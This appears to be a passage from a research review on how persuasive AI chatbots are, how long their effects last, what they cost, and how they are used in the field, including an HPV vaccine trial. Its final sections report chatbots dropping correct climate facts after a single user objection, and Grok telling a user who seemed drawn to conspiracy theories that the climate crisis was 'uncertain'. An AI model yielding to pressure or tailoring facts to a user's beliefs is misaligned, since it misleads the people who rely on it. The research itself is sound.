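| Climate reservations (Czarnek and colleagues) | 1 month | Significant fall | 35 to 40% of it | Unrelated chat |
| Climate scepticism (Hornsey and colleagues) | 2 weeks | Modest fall | None | Press release on climate science |
| Warmth towards transgender people (Crabtree and colleagues) | 1 week | About 4 points out of 100 | Largely gone | No intervention |
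| HPV vaccine intention, default chatbot (Sehgal and colleagues) | 15 and 45 days | d = 0.48 | Not significant at either | No message |
| Same, conversational chatbot | 15 and 45 days | d = 0.33 | d = 0.11, then not significant | No message |
| Same, official materials | 15 and 45 days | d = 0.53 | d = 0.18, then 0.17 | No message |
| Aid to Ukraine (Walter) | 29 days | 0.39 points nearer the middle of a 7-point scale | Still significant | Neutral chat about Ukraine |
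| Legal kidney sales (Sheen) | 1, 7 and 18 weeks | d = 0.42 | d = 0.26, then 0.14 and 0.13 (last two not significant) | Writing a paragraph about one's own view |
| Products with less packaging, whale character (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn) | About 2 months | +0.49 choices out of 4 | +0.66 | No conversation |
| Same, three human characters | About 2 months | +0.40 to +0.61 | +0.26 to +0.45, not significant | No conversation |
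| UK policies, AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 | Neutral chat |
| Same, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4, not significant | Neutral chat |
| Donations to Save the Children, AI | About 4.5 months | +21.3p of £1 | None detected | Neutral chat |
| Conspiracy beliefs (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | 16.8 points out of 100 | Effect remained | Unrelated chat |

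### Attitudes, donations and vaccinations months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to everyone whom AI or a human had tried to persuade in their four experiments. About 69% of the people from the three attitude experiments (2,782) rated the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. Some of AI's effect probably remained, but not much (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3 points). AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk from 5.6 points immediately after the conversations to 1.5 points. The team had not preregistered this follow-up.

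People from the fundraising contest received a new £1 and decided again how much to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 1.4p more than those who had talked with a canvasser, with an interval from 2.2p less to 5.0p more. The difference was originally 14.7p, so most or all of it had disappeared.

This fading matters little when a charity asks for a donation or signature at the end of the conversation, because people give or sign before the effect fades. It matters much more for vaccination, because a parent who decides in favour still has to book an appointment and take the child, perhaps weeks later.

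At both 15 and 45 days in the HPV trial, no group reported more vaccinations than the group that received no message. According to ReachMD, neither the chatbots nor the materials got more parents to click a link for scheduling an appointment. The main question in the trial was about vaccinating within 12 months, so 45 days may be too early to see a difference. But by then only the official materials still had a detectable effect on intentions, so there is little reason to expect a later rise in vaccinations among parents who talked with a chatbot.

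At 15 days, the conversational chatbot still had a small effect, although its immediate effect had been the smallest, while the default chatbot no longer had one. In the earlier analysis of 930 parents by Sehgal and colleagues, neither chatbot had a significant effect at 15 days. The conversational chatbot's result at 15 days is probably mostly chance, because it appears in only one of the two analyses and that chatbot was the weaker of the two.

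In the earlier analysis, the materials had a significant 5.6-point lead over the conversational chatbot at 45 days, but the paper reports no significant lead over the default chatbot.

### Calculating the share that remains

About 15% of the AI's immediate effect in the UK policy experiments lasted (1.9 remaining / 12.9 immediate). Hackenburg's team give 14%, presumably from unrounded figures. For the human persuaders, about 5% lasted (0.4 / 7.3).

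The data don't support the claim that AI's effect lasted three times as well as the human persuaders'. Dividing the ends of the confidence interval for AI's remaining effect by its initial effect of 12.9 gives a range from 3% to 26%. The same calculation for the human persuaders gives −15% to 26%, so the two shares could easily be equal, or the human share could be larger.

These ranges are still too narrow, because they are calculated as if the immediate effect were known exactly. This matters more when the immediate effect is small. If the true figure were 1.5 points higher or lower than 12.9, the share retained would be 13% or 17%. For a hypothetical chatbot with an immediate effect of 2 points, the same margin of error and 1 point left a month later, the estimated share would be 50%, but the true share would be 29% if the immediate effect were really 3.5 points and 200% if it were really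 0.5.

Retention, the later effect divided by the immediate one, is meaningless when the immediate effect is near zero. The text chatbot in the packaging experiment had an immediate effect of 0.002 choices and a later effect of −0.048, so its retention is −2,400%. The whale's retention is 134%, but it is implausible that a conversation would become a third more persuasive after two months with no further contact.

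The share of an effect that remains also depends on the unit. In the HPV trial, the official materials raised intentions by 13.5 points immediately and by 5.9 points at 45 days, so 44% of the effect remained. In Cohen's d, the effect fell from 0.53 to 0.17, so 32% remained. The percentages differ because the standard deviation was evidently larger at 45 days (about 35 points, compared with 25 immediately). Both are correct, but a retention figure in points isn't comparable with one in d.

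Czarnek's 35 to 40% therefore can't be ranked very precisely against the other studies' figures, but it does show that a sizable part of the effect lasted a month. Remshard and colleagues describe Hornsey's effect as fully gone after two weeks. However, Hornsey's immediate effects were small, so even if a third of the effect had remained, it would have been very hard to detect.

### Who comes back for the second survey

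Follow-up surveys can misstate how much of an effect lasts, because people choose whether to answer and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot shifts 50 people's attitudes by 10 points and has no effect on another 50, while a control group doesn't change. The average effect is 5 points. A month later, the people who shifted have kept half of their change, so the true average effect is 2.5 points. If 40 of the people who shifted answer the follow-up, but only 20 of those who didn't, the average among respondents is 3.3 points. Comparing that with the original 5 points would suggest that two thirds of the effect lasted, when only half did.

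One remedy is to recalculate the immediate effect using only the people who came back. In the invented example, those 60 people had an immediate effect of 6.7 points and a later effect of 3.3, so half the effect lasted, which is the right share. Hackenburg's team calculated both of their effects from the same conversations for this reason. But the remedy doesn't correct the later effect of 3.3 points, and it fails if people whose shift has worn off are especially unlikely to return.

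Walter went further and disguised the follow-up. In December 2024, 811 Americans who did not already hold a middle position on Ukraine talked with GPT-4o about the subject for up to six minutes. One version argued for keeping US support at its current level, using fact-checked arguments tailored to each person's side. The control version discussed Ukraine without trying to change anyone's mind. Because the persuasive version argued for less help than some participants wanted, the experiment is evidence about how long persuasion lasts but not about making people more generous.

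The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points among people who heard the arguments and stayed the same in the control group. The control chatbot therefore doesn't seem to have pushed people further from the middle, which would have exaggerated the effect of the arguments, even though it was instructed to leave them feeling validated and more confident in their opinion.

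A month later, Walter invited the participants to a survey that looked unrelated, with a different researcher's name, a new layout and extra questions on other subjects. About 70% took part, and the effect was still significant. People who didn't realise the surveys were connected had no reason to stick to their new answer to please the researcher, or to skip the second survey because they had disliked the chatbot. The immediate effect was nearly the same among those who returned as in the full sample, so they had not been unusually easy to persuade.

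Dropout is a bigger problem in the packaging experiment by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, where only 287 of the 576 participants provided usable data at two months. They were older, more conscientious and more agreeable than those who dropped out. A similar share of every group returned, between 46% and 55%, which makes a serious bias less likely. The researchers also gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the dropouts. This can correct only for measured traits, and nobody measured whether the dropouts still thought about packaging.

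With a smaller sample, an effect can also lose statistical significance without shrinking much. The whale's effect on environmental attitudes was 0.36 points immediately and 0.29 at two months, but the later figure was not significant (95% CI −0.04 to 0.62). On product choices, only the whale group still differed significantly from the control group, but the four characters did not differ significantly from one another. There is therefore no good evidence that the whale's effect lasted longer than that of the Greta Thunberg likeness.

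Sheen's sample fell from 632 people to 350 over 18 weeks. Sheen concludes that the chatbot's effect lasted to the end, because the people who had talked with it were still 0.32 points (on a nine-point scale) more favourable to kidney sales than at the start, while the control group had hardly changed. But when Sheen compared the changes in the two groups directly, the difference was no longer significant at seven weeks or at 18. An effect of about the estimated size (d = 0.13) may well have lasted, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

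### Why some effects last longer

One explanation is that a change lasts when the chatbot has answered a person's own objection. Someone who stopped worrying about carbon taxes because the chatbot addressed the worry may have no reason to start again, whereas a general feeling that climate change matters more has no specific answer to support it. This fits both the difference between Czarnek's and Hornsey's results and the conspiracy study, where the model replied to each person's own reasons.

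The HPV trial comes closest to testing whether answering a person's own objection makes the effect last, and its result is evidence against the idea. Both chatbots knew each parent's main reason for hesitating, but their effects faded, while the effect of materials written for everyone lasted. Parents may have trusted an official source more or found an organised page easier to remember, but the trial can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that answers their own objection or to one that makes a general case, then survey both groups months later. None of the studies in the table did this.

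How long the effects last may also depend on how people process the arguments. Sheen expected conversation to produce lasting change, based on the elaboration likelihood model, but the experiment had no group that only read the same arguments. Hackenburg's team reasoned that the AI's long, fast messages might leave people little time to question them, so its effect should fade faster than that of human persuaders. They saw no sign of faster fading, but they could have missed it because the ranges for both retention figures were wide.

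Memory is the only explanation that a study has measured directly. In a second experiment, Sheen had 867 Americans discuss kidney sales or free trade with a chatbot, and 678 of them returned a week later. People who remembered the conversation vividly had become more favourable to the chatbot's position, while accurate memory of the argument made no difference. This fits poorly with the idea that facts persuade people for as long as they remember them. But Sheen did not vary anyone's memory, and being impressed by a conversation probably makes people remember it more vividly.

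Some people in the packaging experiment also said they remembered the conversation while shopping. One who had talked with the whale wrote, "I didn't think it would stick with me but it did." People who had talked with other characters gave similar accounts, and the researchers did not measure memory, so these comments can't explain the whale's result.

Later opposing messages could weaken an effect over time. This might be why the conspiracy study's effect lasted while shifts on UK policy mostly disappeared, since people hear arguments about policy all the time but may rarely hear a new case for a particular conspiracy theory. None of these studies recorded what participants read or heard between surveys. The later conspiracy experiments show that a second, corrective conversation can undo the effect of the first, but the correction came immediately afterward.

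Neither the UK policy experiments nor the packaging experiment can show whether talking to people again about the same subject keeps effects from fading. Most people in the UK experiments had several conversations, but within each experiment every conversation was about a different policy. In the packaging experiment, participants could have a second session on the same subject with the same partner before the two-month survey. The experiment wasn't designed to isolate the effect of that session, and a technical fault left usable records of it for only 142 people. The whale's later result may therefore reflect two conversations instead of one.

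After the two-month measurement, the conversation groups talked with their partners again. None of them improved significantly more than the control group, but half of the returning participants in the whale group were already choosing the greener product all four times and could not improve. To test whether repetition works, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a second conversation or none, and measure an outcome that still has room to improve. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

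## Field studies and use outside paid surveys

Researchers paid nearly everyone in the experiments so far to take part. Outside a study, people have to choose to talk with a persuasive chatbot, and most probably won't. When one team advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advert sent it at least two messages. A vaccine chatbot that reached Chinese parents through their daughters' schools did much better, and more of those parents booked or obtained the vaccine. Many people already ask ordinary chatbots about cars, heating and climate science. Tests suggest these chatbots often recommend leaving things as they are.

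### How reach changes the total effect

A campaign's total effect is the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect per person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a charity's chatbot moves people by 10 points but only 1% of its audience talk with it. The average shift across the whole audience is 0.1 points. If a short video moves people by 1 point and half the audience watch it, the average shift is 0.5 points. The video has five times the total effect, although the chatbot has ten times the effect on each person it reaches. To match the video, the chatbot would have to reach 5% of the audience.

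Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a piece of digital content tends to vary far more than its effect on each person, so real campaigns may differ more in reach than in persuasiveness. They also note that a conversation with AI may replace some other persuasive message. If a chatbot conversation moves someone 10 points but replaces a leaflet that would have moved them 7, the chatbot has added only 3 points.

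### A vaccine chatbot in Chinese schools

The main field trial, reported in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), included 2,671 parents of girls in 180 classes at ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province. None of the girls had received the HPV vaccine or had an appointment for it. The researchers gave parents in a randomly chosen half of the classes access to a chatbot for two weeks. The other parents received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

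The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and, before replying, looked up information in a database that public health experts had checked. The database covered side effects, common rumours, prices, clinics and how to book. Parents could talk with an "expert", who gave detailed answers with references, or with a warmer "nurse". Coordinators sent parents the link every four days as a reminder.

| Outcome | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual promotion (1,377 parents) |
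|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Vaccination booked | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Either of these | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) |
| Parent consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate, before and after | 74.3%, then 70.9% | 72.1%, then 68.1% |

The difference of 5.3 percentage points in the main outcome means about one extra vaccination or booking for every 19 parents. Most of these were bookings, which parents reported themselves because the area had no single appointment system. The difference in vaccinations alone, which the researchers checked against official records, was 1.2 points, or one extra vaccinated girl for every 80 parents. Some of the bookings will have led to vaccinations later, but the wait for the vaccine version parents preferred could be half a year or more.

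The chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. Willingness fell slightly in both groups, even though Hou's team automatically counted any parent who had booked as strongly willing. But nearly three quarters of parents were willing at the start, so the chatbot may mostly have led willing parents to act. In the petition experiments, signing also rose mostly among people who already supported the cause. The online HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in vaccinations, and parents in that trial started with an average intention of only 27 out of 100.

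The other differences between the two trials also favour the Chinese chatbot. It was compared with ordinary promotion, which many parents may not have noticed, while Sehgal's chatbots were compared with official materials that parents had to spend at least three minutes on. Parents in China could also return to the chatbot whenever they had a question, and it could tell them where to get the vaccine.

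### Conversations or reminders

The reminders are the biggest problem in interpreting this trial. Parents in the chatbot group received a message about the HPV vaccine every four days, while the others received nothing comparable. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders could have raised interest in the vaccine by themselves.

The team's records confirm that 1,054 of the 1,294 parents (81%) opened the chatbot, and all but three of them had a real exchange with it. Most parents logged in once or twice, and a typical session lasted about three minutes. Of the 1,051 parents who had a real exchange, 69 (6.6%) booked or obtained the vaccine, compared with 23 of the other 243 (9.5%). If the conversations caused the extra vaccinations and bookings, we would expect to find them mainly among the parents who talked with the chatbot. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives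 no sign that parents needed to talk with the chatbot to act.

This doesn't prove that the reminders caused the entire effect. Some of the 243 may have used the chatbot but entered details that did not match the team's records, or another family member may have used it. To separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the reminders, researchers would need another group of parents who receive equally frequent reminders with a link to an official web page.

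Parents who interacted with the chatbot more than twice were about twice as likely to book or obtain the vaccine as those who used it less (9.2% against 4.5%). This is weak evidence that the conversations caused the difference, because a parent who is about to book has more reason to come back with questions. Parents who talked with the nurse were also more likely to act than those who talked only with the expert (9.6% against 5.2%), but this is weak evidence too, because parents chose which of the two to talk with.

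The trial could also have underestimated the chatbot's effect. Parents in the comparison group answered a questionnaire about the vaccine at the start, which may have prompted some of them to look into it. Some schools had classes with the chatbot and classes without it, so information could have spread between them. Dropout is unlikely to explain the result, because both groups lost about 19% of parents.

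Class teachers invited parents to the trial, and about 90% of those whose daughters had neither received nor booked the vaccine joined. A health agency that can work through schools may therefore find an audience much more easily than a campaign that relies on adverts. But parents may find a teacher's request hard to refuse, and fewer might open a link from a stranger.

Cost and supply limited what the chatbot could achieve. Families had to pay about $48 a dose for a Chinese-made vaccine or $183 for the imported one. *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*, a press release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, notes that price and waiting times often influence behaviour more than hesitancy does. This may be why half the parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional but only 7% booked or obtained the vaccine. Where the vaccine is free, the effect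 could be larger because willing parents could act at once, or smaller because most of them may already have acted.

The other field experiment on behaviour, *Taming Toxic Talk*, found no detectable change in how people behaved online after talking with a chatbot. Neither experiment covers energy use, recycling, diet or giving. The HPV result is a poor guide to how much a chatbot could change habits such as eating less meat or using less heating, because these take a decision every day, while a vaccination takes a few appointments.

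### The cost of persuading one person

A campaign with a fixed budget needs to know how much each extra supporter costs. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with campaign videos on this measure. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied GPT-3.)

The researchers first measured persuasiveness in paid surveys. In the first experiment, 5,198 Americans watched a three-minute video of a teacher, watched an unrelated video, or talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot raised support for such policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35. More than half of each effect remained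 after five weeks. In the second experiment, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

Chen's team then calculated what it would cost to reach people outside a survey. They assumed that the chatbot and the teacher's video each had an effect of about 5 percentage points after a month, or five extra supporters per 100 people. If a conversation costs $3.68 to arrange, each extra supporter costs about $74 ($3.68 / 0.05).

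| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat, through an advert on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat, through an advert on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen's team assumed that adverts would keep 1% of their survey effect and that chatbots would keep all of theirs. They discounted the adverts because people pay less attention to an advert on YouTube than to a video in a survey, but 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would put the advert's effect at 0.7 points and its cost at about $7 per extra supporter.

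On these figures, the advert costs less than the cheapest chatbot if it keeps more than about 2% of its survey effect. Chen's team had reasons for caution, since political adverts often have minimal effects in real campaigns and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they also used the highest advert price they found, $50 for a thousand views, while Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10.

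The chatbot may also have less effect on people reached through Meta than on survey participants. People who chose to talk may have paid as much attention, but their conversations were often very short. The calculation includes anyone who sent at least one message, whereas the typical survey participant sent four. Of the 102 people who sent a message after seeing the $1 offer, only 73 sent a second. Counting only those 73 would raise the cost per extra supporter from $53 to about $73.

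Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all the money went on finding people and paying them to talk, so cheaper AI would hardly change these figures. A more persuasive model would help more, because doubling the effect would halve the cost per supporter. In the 2026 contests by Hackenburg and colleagues, newer models had much larger immediate effects than human persuaders, which might make the chatbot more competitive on cost. But most of those effects had faded months later, and Chen's calculation depends on the effect that remains after a month.

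### Who would agree to talk

Even if chatbots are cheaper, a campaign can run out of people willing to use them. In the Meta test, 8,253 people saw the advert offering $1, which led to 73 conversations in which the person sent at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing such an advert to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 extra supporters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking with all of them would produce about 5,500 extra supporters. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and produce 21,000, even if the adverts had only 1% of the effect found in the survey.

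The advert came from a university, which people may trust more than a political campaign, so a campaign might get even fewer replies. A charity writing to its own donors could do much better. The test shows how hard it is to recruit strangers online, but an organisation might also use a chatbot in other ways.

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) examined whether people avoid these conversations because the other party is an AI or because someone is trying to persuade them. They asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue that mattered to them, then to imagine that a campaign with a different position wanted to talk with them about it. The researchers randomly varied whether participants would talk with a person or a chatbot, and whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them.

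Average willingness to take part was a little below the midpoint of a seven-point scale in both the UK and the US. People were about as willing to talk with a chatbot as with a person, and the researchers could rule out a difference much larger than 0.2 points. When the intention to persuade was openly stated, willingness was 0.23 points lower in the UK and 0.18 points lower in the US, where the drop just missed statistical significance.

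People nevertheless rated campaigns that used a chatbot more than half a point less acceptable in both countries, thought less of the organisations behind them, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. For a charity, a loss of trust could easily outweigh a few extra signatures. The reaction might be milder towards a cause people already support, since everyone in this experiment imagined a campaign they disagreed with.

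These answers probably overstate how many people would really take part. People can express interest in an imagined conversation without committing to a real one, and the response to the Meta advert was far lower than a rating near the middle of the scale might suggest. In the UK, the more people usually avoided political conversations, the more favourably they responded to the chatbot compared with a person. A chatbot might therefore reach some people who would never talk to a canvasser, although this result was not significant in the US.

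The same difficulty applies to the experiments on persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people the chatbot's purpose halved its effect but did not make them leave early. The researchers note that people in a real campaign could ignore the invitation. An organisation that is honest about its aim may therefore get fewer people to start a conversation and have less effect on those who do.

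Going by this evidence, few people will choose a long persuasive chat with a stranger's chatbot, which is a strong objection to using chatbots to change the general public's minds. The objection matters less when an organisation already has people's attention, as the schools did in China, or when it needs only a small number of people. A local petition, for example, might need only a few hundred names, and in paid studies, conversations with AI raised petition signing by more than 10 percentage points.

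### Headlines that sceptics will open

Another way to reach more people is to make existing material more inviting. Climate sceptics often avoid articles about climate science, so even a persuasive article may have little effect. In *Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics’ Engagement with Climate Science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) used an LLM to rewrite only the headlines of articles.

The researchers asked Meta's Llama 3 for headlines that were true to the article but did not contradict the views of people who think climate change isn't happening. For example, a headline about climate change making aircraft turbulence worse became "Birds May Hold the Key to Predicting Turbulent Skies". A professional fact-checker rejected 19 of the new headlines as not accurate or relevant enough. The researchers dropped another 11 that had made no difference to sceptics in an earlier test, leaving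 28 of the original 58.

In the experiment, 2,000 Americans looked at an imitation social media feed in which about half the headlines were about climate change. They voted each headline up or down and bookmarked ten articles to read later. Among sceptics, the new headlines raised the share of upvotes for climate articles by 11 percentage points. Bookmarks rose by 7 points, but this increase was not significant among sceptics alone. Both effects were significantly larger for sceptics than for people who accept that humans cause climate change.

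The most effective headlines made sceptics expect that they would agree with the article and would not regret reading it. These headlines avoid raising a sceptic's objections rather than answering them.

Everyone then read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked. Their beliefs moved towards the scientific consensus by 0.8 to 2.7 points out of 100, whichever type of headline they had seen. Rewriting the headlines could therefore increase the number of readers but did not make the articles more persuasive. If 7 more sceptics in every 100 read an article and each moved by 2.7 points, the average gain across all 100 would be about 0.2 points. Bago and colleagues caution that demand effects may explain some of the shift.

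The gain could add up if sceptics saw rewritten headlines every day, and upvotes can make an article more visible. But the method works by leaving out what sceptics would object to, and readers may feel misled when they learn what the article is about. The experiment found no general loss of trust but some signs that sceptics regretted bookmarking articles more when the headlines had been rewritten. A news site that used the method daily would need to check whether sceptics keep clicking.

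### Advice from ordinary chatbots

Ordinary chatbots reach far more people than chatbots built to persuade. Chen and colleagues estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If conversations with ordinary chatbots shifted 100 million people by 0.1 points each, the total shift would be ten times that of a campaign chatbot that shifted 100,000 people by 10 points each (these effects are again invented for illustration). It therefore matters what ordinary chatbots recommend when nobody has told them to promote climate action.

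University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 11 LLMs for advice on cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy. The researchers wrote more than 7,500 questions and put each to at least six models, nearly 55,000 prompts in total. The models' answers tended to favour whatever was already common or in place. When the researchers asked whether to go ahead with a policy or plan, 70% of answers were yes if it already existed and 34% if it was new.

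DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, apparently describes the same research and reports that, across 28,800 prompts, models were 7.5 times more likely to advise continuing as before than changing. That ratio must measure something different from the 70% and 34%, whose ratio is only about two to one.

In both Norway and Canada, the models also recommended electric cars less often than buyers choose them. They were more likely to suggest one to a user from Norway, where electric cars are very common, than to a user from Canada. A driver who follows such advice would, on average, be slower to switch than other buyers.

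A model that tends to approve existing plans should also defend a carbon tax already in force, so its preference for the status quo isn't the same as opposition to climate action. The bias slows climate action mainly because most existing cars, heating systems and diets produce high emissions.

The bias also appears to extend beyond climate questions. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which LLMs facing moral dilemmas endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting might help more people. They also leaned towards answering "no", whatever the question. That tendency could partly explain why the Waterloo models approved only 34% of new plans, but not why they approved 70% of existing ones.

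Other evidence suggests that ordinary chatbots are greener. *Greener Than Humans?* found that LLMs expressed stronger environmental attitudes than the average German. All the models it tested recommended actions that would cut a person's emissions, by up to five tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The conflicting findings could both be right if chatbots' answers depend on how people ask. Someone who asks how to live more sustainably may get green advice, while someone who asks which car to buy may get the usual recommendation. Seth Wynes, one of the Waterloo researchers, suggests asking the chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

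### Giving up correct climate facts

Ordinary chatbots can also fail when a user disputes the science. UNESCO and University College London published the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook questions correctly. They did worse when they had to reason. Even the strongest correctly judged whether evidence supported or contradicted a claim only 71% to 77% of the time. When asked whether pairs of climate policies would strengthen each other, weaken each other or simply add up, the models were right 33.8% of the time on average, about the same as guessing.

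The researchers disputed the models' correct answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by inventing evidence. All 15 models changed some of their correct answers, and some models agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

In *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (2026), Das reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points in all. About 80% of the changes came after the first objection, so a single objection was apparently enough to overturn roughly a quarter of the answers, not 80% of them. That is still a lot, because a real sceptic is much more likely to say "I don't think that's right" than to invent a scientific paper.

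Some chatbots may also adapt their answers to a user's outlook before the user disagrees with them. In a 2025 test by the campaign group Global Witness (account reproduced in the AI Incident Database), researchers posed as one user with conventional views and another drawn to conspiracy theories. Grok gave the first user reasonable climate information but told the second that the climate crisis was "uncertain". ChatGPT suggested known climate deniers to the second user but warned that their claims were unreliable. Meta AI gave both users similar information.

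Accuracy also varied by language. The models in the UNESCO report averaged 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, and 78.3% in Swahili. A health agency or charity that tests a chatbot only in English could overestimate the chatbot's accuracy for people who use other languages.

None of these tests measured whether the advice changed anyone's mind or behaviour. A chatbot that gives in to a sceptic may make them more confident, or they may ignore it because it changes its answer so easily. The studies of students using ChatGPT and of climate doubters talking with GPT-3 don't settle this, because neither had a control group. A better test would randomly assign people to use an ordinary chatbot for their questions about cars, food and heating, or to do without one, and then compare what they bought over several months. This would be difficult because many people in the control group would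 have to stop using a chatbot.
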